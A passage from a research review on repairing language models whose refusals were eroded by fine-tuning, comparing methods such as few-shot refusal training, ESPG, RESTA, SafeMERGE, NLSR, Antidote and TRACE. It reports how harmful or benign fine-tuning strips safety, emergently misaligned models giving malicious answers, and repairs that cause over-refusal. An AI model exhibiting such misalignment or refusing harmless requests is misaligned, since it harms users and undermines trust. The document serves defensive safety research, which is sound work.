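| Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 63.1 | 27.6 | 28.1 | 66.5 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 256 | 74.0 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 73.7 | 48.5 | 50.7 | 78.6 | 65.5 |

The models recovered their refusals but little of their lost knowledge. The first Llama model's ASR returned to zero, but it regained only two of the 36 points it had lost on MMLU. Fifty refusals evidently restore one behaviour without undoing the fine-tuning as a whole, and the model may still be badly damaged in other ways. The second Llama model answered MMLU's four-choice questions only slightly better than chance.

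The repair lowered scores on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, by 10.6 and 13.0 points in the two models with the most extra safety training. Guo and colleagues treat this as an exception, and no benchmark score moved by more than about two points in the models they had fine-tuned with LoRA. They did not measure over-refusal, so the drop on BoolQ is the only hint of what else the repair changed. They also give no benchmark scores for repairs of the ordinary instruct models, the ones most customers would fine-tune.

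Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used different methods, but both found that about ten weight updates on refusals can return a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters to its original refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests. Both relied on HEx-PHI for their main results, however, so their agreement is little evidence that the finding holds for other kinds of request.

### Thirty prompts for a reasoning model

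Training a model to write out its reasoning before it answers can also erode refusals. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) studied VibeThinker-3B, an open reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful requests, with eight answers to each, Qwen2.5-3B gave unsafe output 10.5% of the time and VibeThinker 15.4%. The judge read the visible reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model can work out harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refuse.

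Their repair, ESPG, uses 30 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. It doesn't show the model any refusals to imitate. A judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scores what the model writes, and the training favours weights that earn higher scores. For a harmful request, the reward is

0.75 × (5 − a)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − t)/4,

where a and t are the harmfulness of the answer and of the reasoning trace on a scale from 1 to 5. A complete refusal earns 1 and full compliance earns 0. For a harmless request, the reward rises with the helpfulness of the answer, so the model loses points if it refuses. A missing answer earns nothing.

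ESPG improves the weights with evolution strategies, which need no gradients. In each round, it makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores their answers. It then moves the model towards the noise that earned high scores and away from the noise that earned low ones. If ĝ is the resulting direction, α the learning rate and θ₀ the weights of the released VibeThinker, each round sets

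θ ← θ + αĝ − αλ(θ − θ₀).

The last term pulls the model back towards its starting point, the less safe reasoning model, so this protects the reasoning skill and not the earlier refusals.

During training, a system prompt tells the model to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones. Without it, the model might answer the hardest requests unsafely every time, and the scores would give it nothing to learn from. Latif and colleagues removed this prompt for the tests because users of an open model may not supply one.

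ESPG lowered the unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below that of Qwen2.5-3B. This 5.5-point improvement is 112% of the 4.9-point safety loss, but the share recovered is very uncertain because the loss was so small. The 95% interval for the improvement is 3.5 to 7.6 points, which alone puts the share between 71% and 155%. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems went from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

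Small amounts of data do not help with every training method. With the same reward and 1,000 prompts, GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, left the unsafe rate at 15.2%, and the model solved ten fewer mathematics problems. Latif and colleagues got no better results from GRPO with 30 to 800 prompts. They caution that the two methods had different budgets, so the comparison doesn't show that evolution strategies are better in general. They did not try training on 30 written refusals, as Guo and colleagues did.

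ESPG reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the computation. It generated 90,000 answers during training, compared with 19,200 for GRPO, and a commercial model had to score them. A provider with little safety data but plenty of computing power might accept this. A provider that already has 30 good refusals could first try ordinary fine-tuning, which takes far less computation.

Latif and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They trained one model with one random seed. The same judge scored the answers in both training and testing, so the model may have learned that judge's preferences. They had also used the 200 test requests to check earlier versions of the method. They did not test for over-refusal, though the harmless half of the training prompts should discourage it. The results were also noisy with one answer per request. GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the untreated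 model's in one test run and 5.5 points below it in another with matching settings, so they switched to eight answers per request.

### Reversing emergent misalignment

At first sight, emergent misalignment seems just as easy to reverse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with security holes. They then asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. Next, they trained the misaligned model on secure code, four examples at a time.

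After 35 updates, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. The paper reports using 120 examples, although 35 batches of four make 140. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the same work, reports 30 updates and 120 examples. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, leaving a score of 0.5% after 35 updates.

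Neither dataset was about refusing harmful requests. This sets the reversal apart from the repairs above, because general harmless data erodes refusals in other experiments. The two kinds of damage also look different in tests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested emergently misaligned models with StrongREJECT and found that their handling of harmful requests had hardly changed, even though they gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A provider therefore can't assume that a repair for one problem also fixes the other.

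The reversal was also less complete on a broader set of tests than on the main score. Every kind of bad behaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, while data from the same subject does more to remove the behaviour itself.

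Such retraining may only make the model forget the bad examples, without teaching it anything about good behaviour. A comment in the discussion of *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, by Tennant, Timm and colleagues, raises this possibility, along with the question of whether unrelated text would have the same effect. The result with health advice fits this explanation, since the subject of the correction made little difference to the main score. The insecure code that remained after retraining fits it less well, because forgetting the bad training should have removed that habit too.

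Rao and colleagues tested how much the quick reversal depends on the data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, and then on the risky advice again. They tracked the change by asking the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, at regular points in training. The model became misaligned in the first phase, recovered within 40 safe examples, and stayed aligned when they repeated the harmful training.

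The immunity depended on the length of the answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the repaired model again.

They are inconsistent about what this means for the speed of the repair. In the abstract, they state that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. In the results section, they make the narrower claim that the repaired model could lose its alignment a second time, and in the caption of the length-matched plot they still describe realignment soon after the change. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that the repair lasts, but much weaker reason to doubt that a few dozen examples can produce it.

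Length could confound the results in the same way when the repair trains on refusals. Refusals are usually far shorter than harmful answers, and the example that Zhang and colleagues selected has about ten words. A useful control would train the eroded model for the same ten updates on short, helpful answers to harmless questions. If the ASR fell nearly as far, brevity or forgetting would explain more of the repair than the refusal would. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues report such a control.

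## Restoring safety by changing the weights directly

A fine-tuned model has the same architecture as the safe model it came from, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Subtracting one set of weights from the other gives the difference at each weight. A repair can add some of these differences to the fine-tuned model, copy some of the original values back, or average the two models. Papers often describe these methods as requiring no training or alignment work, but all of them use harmful prompts, safety examples or a second model at some point.

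### Adding a safety vector

An early and much-copied version is RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, built on the assumption that fine-tuning adds something useful and subtracts some safety:

eroded weights = aligned weights + task change − λ × safety vector.

The repair puts the safety back:

repaired weights = eroded weights + γ × safety vector.

If γ equals λ, only the task change remains. Nobody knows λ in practice, so Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for every model.

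The safety vector is the aligned model's weights minus the weights of an unaligned model. To get the unaligned model, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. The pretrained model would be a poor choice because it lacks training in helpfulness as well as safety, so the vector would reflect both.

Take an invented model with two weights. The aligned version has the weights (2.0, 1.0) and the unsafe copy has (1.2, 1.1), so the safety vector is (0.8, −0.1). Fine-tuning on a customer's task moves the aligned model to (1.6, 1.5). Adding half the safety vector gives

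(1.6, 1.5) + 0.5 × (0.8, −0.1) = (2.0, 1.45).

The first weight returns to its safe value, and the second keeps 0.45 of the 0.5 it gained from the task. With γ = 1 the result would be (2.4, 1.4), which overshoots the first weight's safe value and removes more of the task change from the second.

Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on five harmless datasets, covering programming, mathematics and instructions in three languages. Averaged over three sets of harmful questions, RESTA lowered the rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The original model's rate was 1.5%, so RESTA recovered about 79% of the lost safety after LoRA and about 100% after full fine-tuning. These averages exclude a fourth test set, which supplied the 100 questions used to compute the safety vector. Task scores fell by an average of 2.4% of their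 value after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning.

The vector also worked in other languages, but less well. On Vietnamese translations of harmful questions, the LoRA models fell from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

All of this erosion came from harmless data, and RESTA's default settings are too weak to repair worse damage. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, tested those settings on a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on database-query data that included 1,500 harmful examples. The harmful rate fell only from 59.6% to 56.4%. They then trained the unsafe copy for longer and on more of its weights. The resulting stronger vector cut the rate to 0.3% but seriously hurt performance on three of their five tasks.

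Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *SafeMERGE*. They could not obtain the original 100 questions, so they built their vector from other harmful data. Their repair lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 77.0% to 56.3%. The model had scored 54.6% before any fine-tuning, so the repair removed nearly all of the improvement. Later methods mostly try to avoid this by changing fewer weights.

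### Copying selected weights back

Yang and colleagues reset a small part of the eroded model's weights to their original values. To find that part, they run harmful prompts through both the eroded and the original model and record the activations at the last token, two-thirds of the way through the layers. They average these over the prompts to get one vector per model. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between the two vectors, so it is lowest when the eroded model represents harmful prompts as the original does.

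They then compute the gradient g of this loss for every weight up to that layer. A weight with the value w_f in the eroded model and w in the original is a candidate if

g × (w_f − w) > 0,

which means that a gradient step would move it towards its original value. In the two-weight example, the first weight fell from 2.0 to 1.6, so it qualifies if g is negative. The method copies back the 0.2% of candidates with the largest gradients, then repeats the whole procedure for up to 20 rounds. At most about 4% of the weights change. If task performance drops by more than 5% in the first five rounds, the method starts again and undoes a fifth of the copied weights in every round, choosing those that matter most for harmless prompts.

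The tests covered 125 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of five original models, five tasks and five levels of contamination with harmful data. The average harmful rate fell from 33.3% to 1.7%, and task performance fell by 2.9%. Adding refusals to the customer's data reduced task performance less but was usually less effective at restoring safety. In one comparison on a text-classification task, it left harmful rates between 0.1% and 14.4% across the five models and barely changed accuracy. Copying weights left rates between 0.1% and 6.7% and lowered accuracy by two to four points.

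Some of these repairs made the model much safer than it was before fine-tuning. The original Mistral-7B answered 35.5% of the HEx-PHI requests harmfully, and training on 100 harmful examples raised this to 87.3%. The repair lowered it to 1.8%. Every weight in the repaired model comes from one of two models that were both far less safe, so the repair must have done something other than restore the original model's refusals.

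Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest what happened. In all five models, the repair moved the activations for harmless prompts closer to the original model's activations for harmful ones, even closer than they had been before fine-tuning. They count this as a benefit, since the repaired models reject harmful prompts that the originals had accepted. But one would also expect this shift in a model that refuses too much. The repaired models mostly kept their task and benchmark scores, but such scores are a poor measure of over-refusal.

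### Merging layers and transplanting neurons

SafeMERGE works on whole layers of a LoRA fine-tune and leaves many of them alone. For each layer, Djuhera and colleagues subtract the pretrained weights from the instruct model's weights. The resulting matrix V serves as a map of what alignment changed. From it they compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖ and compare the fine-tuning update ΔW with its projection:

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW).

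A low ρ means that much of the update lies outside the directions that alignment used. If ρ is below a threshold, usually around 0.7, the layer's update becomes a weighted average such as

0.8 × task update + 0.2 × safe update.

The safe update comes from a separate copy of the instruct model, fine-tuned on harmful requests with safe answers.

The test can't detect updates that oppose the safety direction, although Djuhera and colleagues describe it as finding both unrelated and opposed updates. An update and its exact reverse have the same ρ, because the minus sign appears on both sides and cancels. So a layer that undoes alignment along these directions passes as easily as one that strengthens it.

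Choosing layers with the test still worked better than using a simpler rule based on how far the weights had moved. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained on mathematics began with 78.2% accuracy and answered 28.3% of the DirectHarm4 requests harmfully. With the distance rule, accuracy fell to 42.1% and the harmful rate to 17.4%. With ρ, accuracy was 78.5% and the harmful rate was 8.8%, compared with 11.3% for the unmodified instruct model.

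SafeMERGE adds new safety training to the model by merging in a safer copy, so the result can be safer than the original. After mathematics training, Qwen-2-7B scored 25.3% on the same requests, and SafeMERGE lowered this to 8.2%, below the original model's 18.2%. Djuhera and colleagues made safe copies with 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest. They apparently chose it using the same two test sets they later used to score the repaired models, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. Mixing 2,500 of the same safety examples into the mathematics data gave 13.7% for Qwen-2, which was worse than merging, but the two methods tied at 7.5% for Llama-2.

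Yi, Zheng and colleagues, in *NLSR*, select individual entries in the LoRA matrices, which they call neurons. They first exaggerate the model's safety training to get a reference model:

reference = (1 + β) × preference-trained weights − β × weights before preference training.

With β = 0.9, a weight that preference training raised from 1.0 to 1.2 becomes 1.38. The method then keeps the 20% of entries that contribute most to the reference model's answers on safety data. Finally, it compares these entries with the same entries in the customer's model, layer by layer. The layers that differ most from the reference model are the most likely to receive its values, although the choice is partly random.

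NLSR only partly restored safety, but it did little damage to task accuracy. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on 1,000 task examples, 5% of them harmful. The transplant lowered the harmful rate from 53.2% to 15.4% after mathematics training and from 55.7% to 19.7% after news classification training. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points in mathematics and fell by one point in news classification.

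The repair needed a good reference model. In a separate test on news classification, the harmful rate was 44.4% without the exaggeration step and 29.9% with it. When the original safety training consisted only of imitating written answers, with no preference training, the repair barely worked, lowering the harmful rate on a film-review task from 53.3% to 46.6%.

### Repair without a safe checkpoint

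Antidote deletes weights instead of replacing them, so it needs no safe model. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, run harmful requests and answers through the eroded model and score each weight by

|weight| × size of the inputs it receives.

Antidote scores each weight by multiplying it by the size of its inputs, so a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of 1.0 with inputs of size 1 scores 1. It then sets the highest-scoring 20% of weights to zero, or 5% for mathematics, on the theory that these weights produce the harmful answers.

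The results give this theory little support. Across five levels of contamination, the method lowered the average harmful rate of Llama-2-7B only from 73.5% to 60.9%, and accuracy dropped by two points. When the customer's data were entirely harmless, the rate went from 52.3% to 52.9%, so the method did not repair the loss of safety that careful customers are likely to cause.

Using harmful examples to score the weights also made little difference. The average harmful rate was 68.5% with harmless data and 67.4% with harmful data. Most of Antidote's effect seems to come from deleting large, heavily used weights of any kind. Such weights also contribute to useful abilities, and accuracy on mathematics dropped from 21.9% to 16.1%.

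Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, got much better results without copying anything from a safe model. Their method raises the loss on harmful examples, which makes harmful text less probable, while it limits the rise in loss on examples of the customer's task. The basic update is

Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L(harmful),

where ∇L(harmful) is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the curvature of the task loss. Curvature measures how quickly the task suffers when a weight moves. Suppose that two weights have the same harmful gradient of 1, but the task's curvature is 10 for one and 0.5 for the other. Ignoring interactions between them, their updates are 0.1 and 2, so nearly all of the change goes to the weight that the task can spare. The full matrix H would be far too large to compute for a language model, so Bach and colleagues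 restrict the method to LoRA weights and use a standard approximation.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and tested the repaired versions on 382 AdvBench requests. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 0% of the requests, Qwen-2.5-7B to 1.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B to 3.0%. With the best competing method, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 8.1%. They report that the repaired models performed comparably to the fine-tuned models on Dolly.

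They justify the method by arguing that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact and only moves it to less influential parts of the model. Their main evidence is that, across six models, the loss on individual harmful examples before fine-tuning correlated with the loss afterwards at 0.77 or more, while for everyday instructions the correlation was usually close to zero. This shows that the same harmful examples remained relatively hard for the model to predict, but not that the refusals survived. The repair would make harmful answers less likely whether or not they had.

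### Patches prepared in advance

A company that sells fine-tuning has to repair many models and can't predict how badly each customer's fine-tuning will damage a model's safety, so a repair of fixed strength will be too weak for some models and too strong for others. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, July 2026) trains a single patch against many degrees of damage.

The training alternates between two steps. In the first, the provider switches the patch off and updates the model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones, which erodes it a little further. In the second, the provider freezes the model, switches the patch on and updates only the patch, using refusals and ordinary examples:

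φ ← φ − η∇L(θₜ + φ; refusals and task examples).

Here θₜ is the model after t rounds of erosion, φ is the patch and η is the learning rate. The patch therefore has to restore refusals at every stage of erosion without changing ordinary answers. It is a LoRA adapter that the provider adds to each customer's model. Adding it takes about half a second and requires no customer data or tuning.

Li and colleagues tested the patch after full fine-tuning on three harmful datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on StrongREJECT.

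| Repair | Llama-3.1-8B: 100 | 500 | 1,000 | Qwen3.5-9B: 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| One-example training | 100 | 67 | 13 | 36 | 53 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

RESTA and one-example training, which both need few resources, restored safety in the lightly damaged Llama model but failed on the heavily damaged one. The one-example result conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' finding that damage from 1,000 harmful examples was no harder to repair than damage from 100. The three datasets here differ in content as well as size, so the number of examples may not have caused the failure.

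TRACE's lead was smaller when the harmful data were mixed with a real task. SafeDelta, which removes the customer's weight changes that affect safety, produced 98% to 100% safe answers in these six tests, compared with 94% to 100% for TRACE. Task accuracy with TRACE stayed within 1.7 points of the unrepaired model's.

A perfect score on StrongREJECT is more than restoration usually requires, because an unmodified instruct model scored poorly on it in Guo and colleagues' study. The patch probably makes the model refuse some requests that the original model would have answered, and some of those requests may be harmless.

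Other patches leave the fine-tuned weights unchanged. The policy patch in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) is a short learned prefix that steers a model towards the behaviour of a safer one, and HyperSafe adds a classifier. These additions can't damage what the model learned from the customer's fine-tuning, but like BackdoorAlign's secret string, they only protect the model while its host keeps them in place.

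### How much data these repairs use

| Method | Data for the repair | Other models needed | Sizes tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | 100 harmful questions with harmful answers | Aligned model and an unsafe copy | 7B |
| Yang and colleagues | 256 harmful prompts; sometimes 256 task prompts and a task test | Aligned model | 2B to 32B |
| SafeMERGE | 100 to 2,500 safety examples | Pretrained model, instruct model and a safety-tuned copy | 7B and 8B |
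| NLSR | 2,000 preference examples, plus safety data to locate neurons | Exaggerated version of the aligned model | 8B |
| Antidote | 2,000 harmful examples with answers | None | 7B |
| Curvature-aware restoration | Harmful examples and task examples | None for the update | 7B and 8B |
| TRACE | 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples, plus refusals | Aligned model, eroded on purpose | 8B and 9B |

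All of these methods rely on some training data. Yi and colleagues call NLSR training-free, and the customer's model does undergo no further training, but the reference model is trained on 2,000 preference examples. Bhardwaj and colleagues call RESTA a no-cost solution, but somebody has to train the unsafe copy. Curvature-aware restoration follows a gradient on the eroded model itself, which is training by most definitions.

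The description is more reasonable for a provider, which can use data and computing once per base model to make a safety vector, a safe copy or a TRACE patch, then reuse it for every customer. Each repair then takes almost no additional data or computing. Someone with a single eroded model doesn't benefit from this reuse.

The number of prompts can also understate how much information a method uses when it has access to the original model. Yang and colleagues cut their harmful prompts from 256 to 16 with little effect on the harmful rate, but the prompts only help to locate the weights to restore. The restored values come from the developer's entire safety training, so this result can't be compared directly with the ten refusals that Guo and colleagues used without a safe checkpoint.

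A provider with a safe checkpoint could also have it write ten refusals and train the eroded model on them. One-example training takes about a minute once the example is chosen, while the faster version of Yang and colleagues' method takes about 47 minutes for a 7B model. The extra time might be worth it for a badly damaged model, because one-example training did poorly in Li and colleagues' harder tests. But Li and colleagues did not test Yang and colleagues' method, or training on ten or fifty refusals, on the same models.

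## Why so little data can be enough

A model with 8 billion weights can regain its refusals after about ten updates on one to ten examples. The usual explanation combines claims from Guo and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Put together, they form an argument with three premises:

1. Fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harmful requests intact and breaks only the link from recognition to refusal.
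2. The correction that repairs this link lies in a few directions.
3. The number of those directions does not grow with the size of the model.

If all three hold, a few examples should be enough at any size.

A toy model shows how this would work. Suppose a model represents each request x as a vector h(x) and is more likely to refuse when the score w·h(x) is high, where w is a set of weights. If it currently refuses x with probability p, one training step on a refusal adds η(1 − p)h(x) to w, where η is the learning rate. The score of any other request x′ then changes by

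η(1 − p) h(x)·h(x′).

One example therefore changes the score of every request that the model represents similarly. Suppose, for illustration, that h(x)·h(x′) is 0.8 for two harmful requests and 0.1 for a harmful and a harmless one. The step then raises the score of an unseen harmful request eight times as much as that of a harmless one. A harmless request that sounds dangerous might have a similarity of 0.6, so its score would rise three quarters as much as a harmful request's, which would cause over-refusal. If fine-tuning had given the harmful requests unrelated vectors, each would need its own example.

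### Do eroded models still recognise harmful requests?

The broadest evidence that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones comes from Cao and colleagues. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to separate the two kinds of request in eight original models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data. When the probes read the activations at the last token of the request, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every version, including a Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

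The activations changed a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, just before the answer begins. Harmful and harmless requests kept a median of 38% of their original separation there in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten points, compared with 87% in the other versions. Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between the rise in compliance and the remaining separation was −0.87. The activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones, and they had moved furthest for the harmful requests that the model went on to answer.

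These results fit the first premise well, but the near-perfect scores are partly an artefact because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, so a probe could pick up differences in style. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also can't show that the model uses the information it detects. The argument depends on the surviving signal helping to restore refusals, and Cao and colleagues leave open whether it can.

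*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports a similar pattern after fine-tuning on harmful data. Harmful requests still mostly ranked above harmless ones, although the original cut-off often failed to separate them. However, pretrained models that had never had safety training separated the requests almost as well as the safety-trained ones. The ability to recognize harmful requests therefore seems to come from pretraining. Its survival can't fully explain why repair needs so little data, because a handful of examples should then also be enough to teach a pretrained model to refuse. Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of examples for a large improvement, though they mixed them into 20,000 ordinary instructions, so the comparison is loose. A model whose safety has eroded probably also keeps something from its safety training.

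Guo and colleagues looked for that remainder with a technique known as the logit lens. A language model computes its next word layer by layer, and only the last layer's activations normally go through the final step that turns them into word scores. The logit lens applies this step to the earlier layers too, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. At the position where the answer begins, Guo and colleagues computed

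refusal margin = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word.

In a Llama-3.1-8B with extra safety training, the margin of refusal words over compliance words became positive near the output. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the scores of refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so the margin never became positive. The tendency to refuse was still present, but the tendency to comply was stronger. This explains why so little data can restore safety better than recognition alone does, since the training only has to make the existing tendency to refuse the stronger of the two. The explanation would be more convincing with the same measurement from a pretrained model, where the scores of refusal words might also rise somewhat.

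The logit lens only observes, so they also intervened. They ran the same harmful request through the safe and the eroded model, copied the activations of one layer from the safe model into the eroded one, and let the eroded model finish the computation. The effect of the swap is

(margin after the swap − eroded margin) / (safe margin − eroded margin).

Replacing the eroded model's final-layer activations with the safe model's restored 96.9% of the margin. The reverse swap turned the safe model's margin negative. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change in behaviour.

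That conclusion is too strong. After the final layer, only a normalisation and the conversion to word scores remain, so copying its activations more or less copies the answer. The swap would therefore restore nearly all of the margin wherever in the network the damage had occurred. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses the same last-layer swap as the ceiling for its other measurements, which is more sensible. In that paper's six models, damaged with harmful data, swaps well below the last layer recovered at least half as many refusals as the ceiling. Cao and colleagues could see the change by the middle of the network in five of their eight models. These results are compatible with the premise, which requires a broken link between recognition and refusal but not a break at any particular depth.

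In their other intervention, Guo and colleagues made the eroded models begin their answers with a refusal opening, such as "I'm sorry", without changing the models themselves. This lowered the ASR from 85.7% to 34.85% in a Llama model that had received 256 extra safety examples before the erosion, and from 59.6% to 2.12% in one that had received about 10,000. They argue that the models must have retained their knowledge about safety, since the opening contains none.

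But an answer that starts with an apology will usually go on to decline, whatever the request was. A model that could no longer recognise harm could therefore pass this test by continuing the apology in the most common way. Starting answers to harmless requests with the same words would show the difference, because a model that still recognised harm should more often recover and help. Guo and colleagues report no such test. The longer safety training also used thousands of refusals written by GPT-4o. If many of them began with similar words, the opening would have matched a pattern the model had practised often, which may also explain the gap between the two models.

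### Does the correction lie in a few directions?

Training changes weights along the gradient of the loss. For one weight matrix, this gradient is itself a matrix G, and a singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of simple parts:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part is one direction of change, made from two vectors, and its singular value σ gives its size, with the largest first. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of the gradient the first k directions hold with the energy ratio

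(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … for all directions).

If the singular values are 3, 1 and 1, for example, the first direction holds 9/11, or 82%, of the energy. The table gives the ratios for the gradient of a refusal in four models, whose matrices have thousands of possible directions.

| Directions kept | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
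| 20 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Any short text would give similarly striking numbers. Each token adds at most one direction to the gradient of a matrix, so a 40-token example can produce at most 40 directions, whatever its content. By the same rule, an example of under 100 tokens would score exactly 1 in the last row, so the measured gradients probably include more text than the short question and answer used for the repair. The useful comparison would be with harmless answers of the same length. Zhang and colleagues describe the ratios for safety gradients as the highest, but they don't report ratios for any other gradients.

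In a more direct test, the researchers kept only the gradient's top k directions in each matrix, applied these to the eroded model as a one-off correction, and measured safety again. They report in the main text that 20 directions restored safety to its earlier level, but in the appendix they describe a near match at 50. Either way, most of the gradient's directions were unnecessary. Still, 20 directions per matrix add up to 4,480 in Llama-2-7B, which has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers.

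One example can stand in for many only if different refusals push the weights the same way. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared the gradient of a single refusal with the average gradient over their whole safety set, using

overlap = ‖UᵀŪ‖² / (the smaller of the two numbers of directions),

where the columns of U and Ū are the u vectors of the two gradients and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions have nothing in common and 1 if one set lies entirely within the other. For three general refusals in the four models, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94.

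High overlap is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure does not account for the sizes or signs of the directions, so two gradients that pushed the weights in exactly opposite ways would score 1. The score also rises with the number of directions in the larger set. If the average gradient spanned 3,000 of 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated example would be expected to score about 0.73. An average over 256 examples could easily span that many, unless the calculation dropped the small directions. The comparison also covers only general refusals. Refusals on specific topics repaired the model less reliably, and it would be useful to know whether their overlap was lower.

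Guo and colleagues do compare refusals with something else. They use the Fisher matrix, which averages over N examples:

F = (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_N g_Nᵀ) / N,

where gᵢ is the gradient of the log-probability of answer i. Its eigenvalues measure how sensitive the model's answers are to changes along particular directions. Near a trained model, moving the weights a distance α along a direction with eigenvalue λ changes the model's distribution of answers by roughly ½λα². A few large eigenvalues mean that a few directions matter much more than the others.

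They computed this for 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. The top direction accounted on average for 49.1% of the measured total for refusals and 27.1% for science. In the next-to-last layer, the figures were 71.8% and 22.3%. A rule of thumb for counting the directions that matter gave a modest difference, with eight for refusals and eleven for science. Some of the concentration may come from the wording, because refusals tend to repeat the same few phrases while science answers vary. Repetitive answers to harmless questions would be the right control here too.

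Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised the largest eigenvalue in one matrix of the final layer 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues read this as the refusal link becoming fragile. Part of the rise may only reflect that the model had stopped refusing, because gradients grow as an answer becomes less probable. This is also why mixed-in safety examples correct a model more strongly once its refusals start to slip. It can't fully explain the result, because the eigenvalues in the middle layers fell. Still, large gradients offer a simple explanation for fast repair. The first few refusal examples change an eroded model a lot, and the effect shrinks as the model starts refusing again.

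Other work makes it less plausible that safety depends on a small, separate set of directions. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) concludes that the directions with the strongest effects amplify both useful and harmful behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction in the activations for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and close to 0 for some pairs (1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). But pushing the activations along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The correction could therefore still involve few directions, but it would be hard to apply without affecting other behaviour.

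The number of directions also seems to depend on the damage. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* removed the two largest directions from the weight change caused by harmful fine-tuning. This restored most refusals after short fine-tunes of the attention layers, but far fewer in a Llama model after training that was longer or changed more matrices. That may help explain why one-example training failed on the more heavily damaged models in Li and colleagues' tests.

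### Does the number of directions stay the same in larger models?

Zhang and colleagues support the claim about size with a theorem on gradient descent. Let L be the loss on the safety data, L* its lowest possible value and ∇L its gradient. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Limited curvature.** Near each point on the training path, a matrix H bounds the curvature of the loss from above. Its largest eigenvalue is at most ℓ, and its effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most r.
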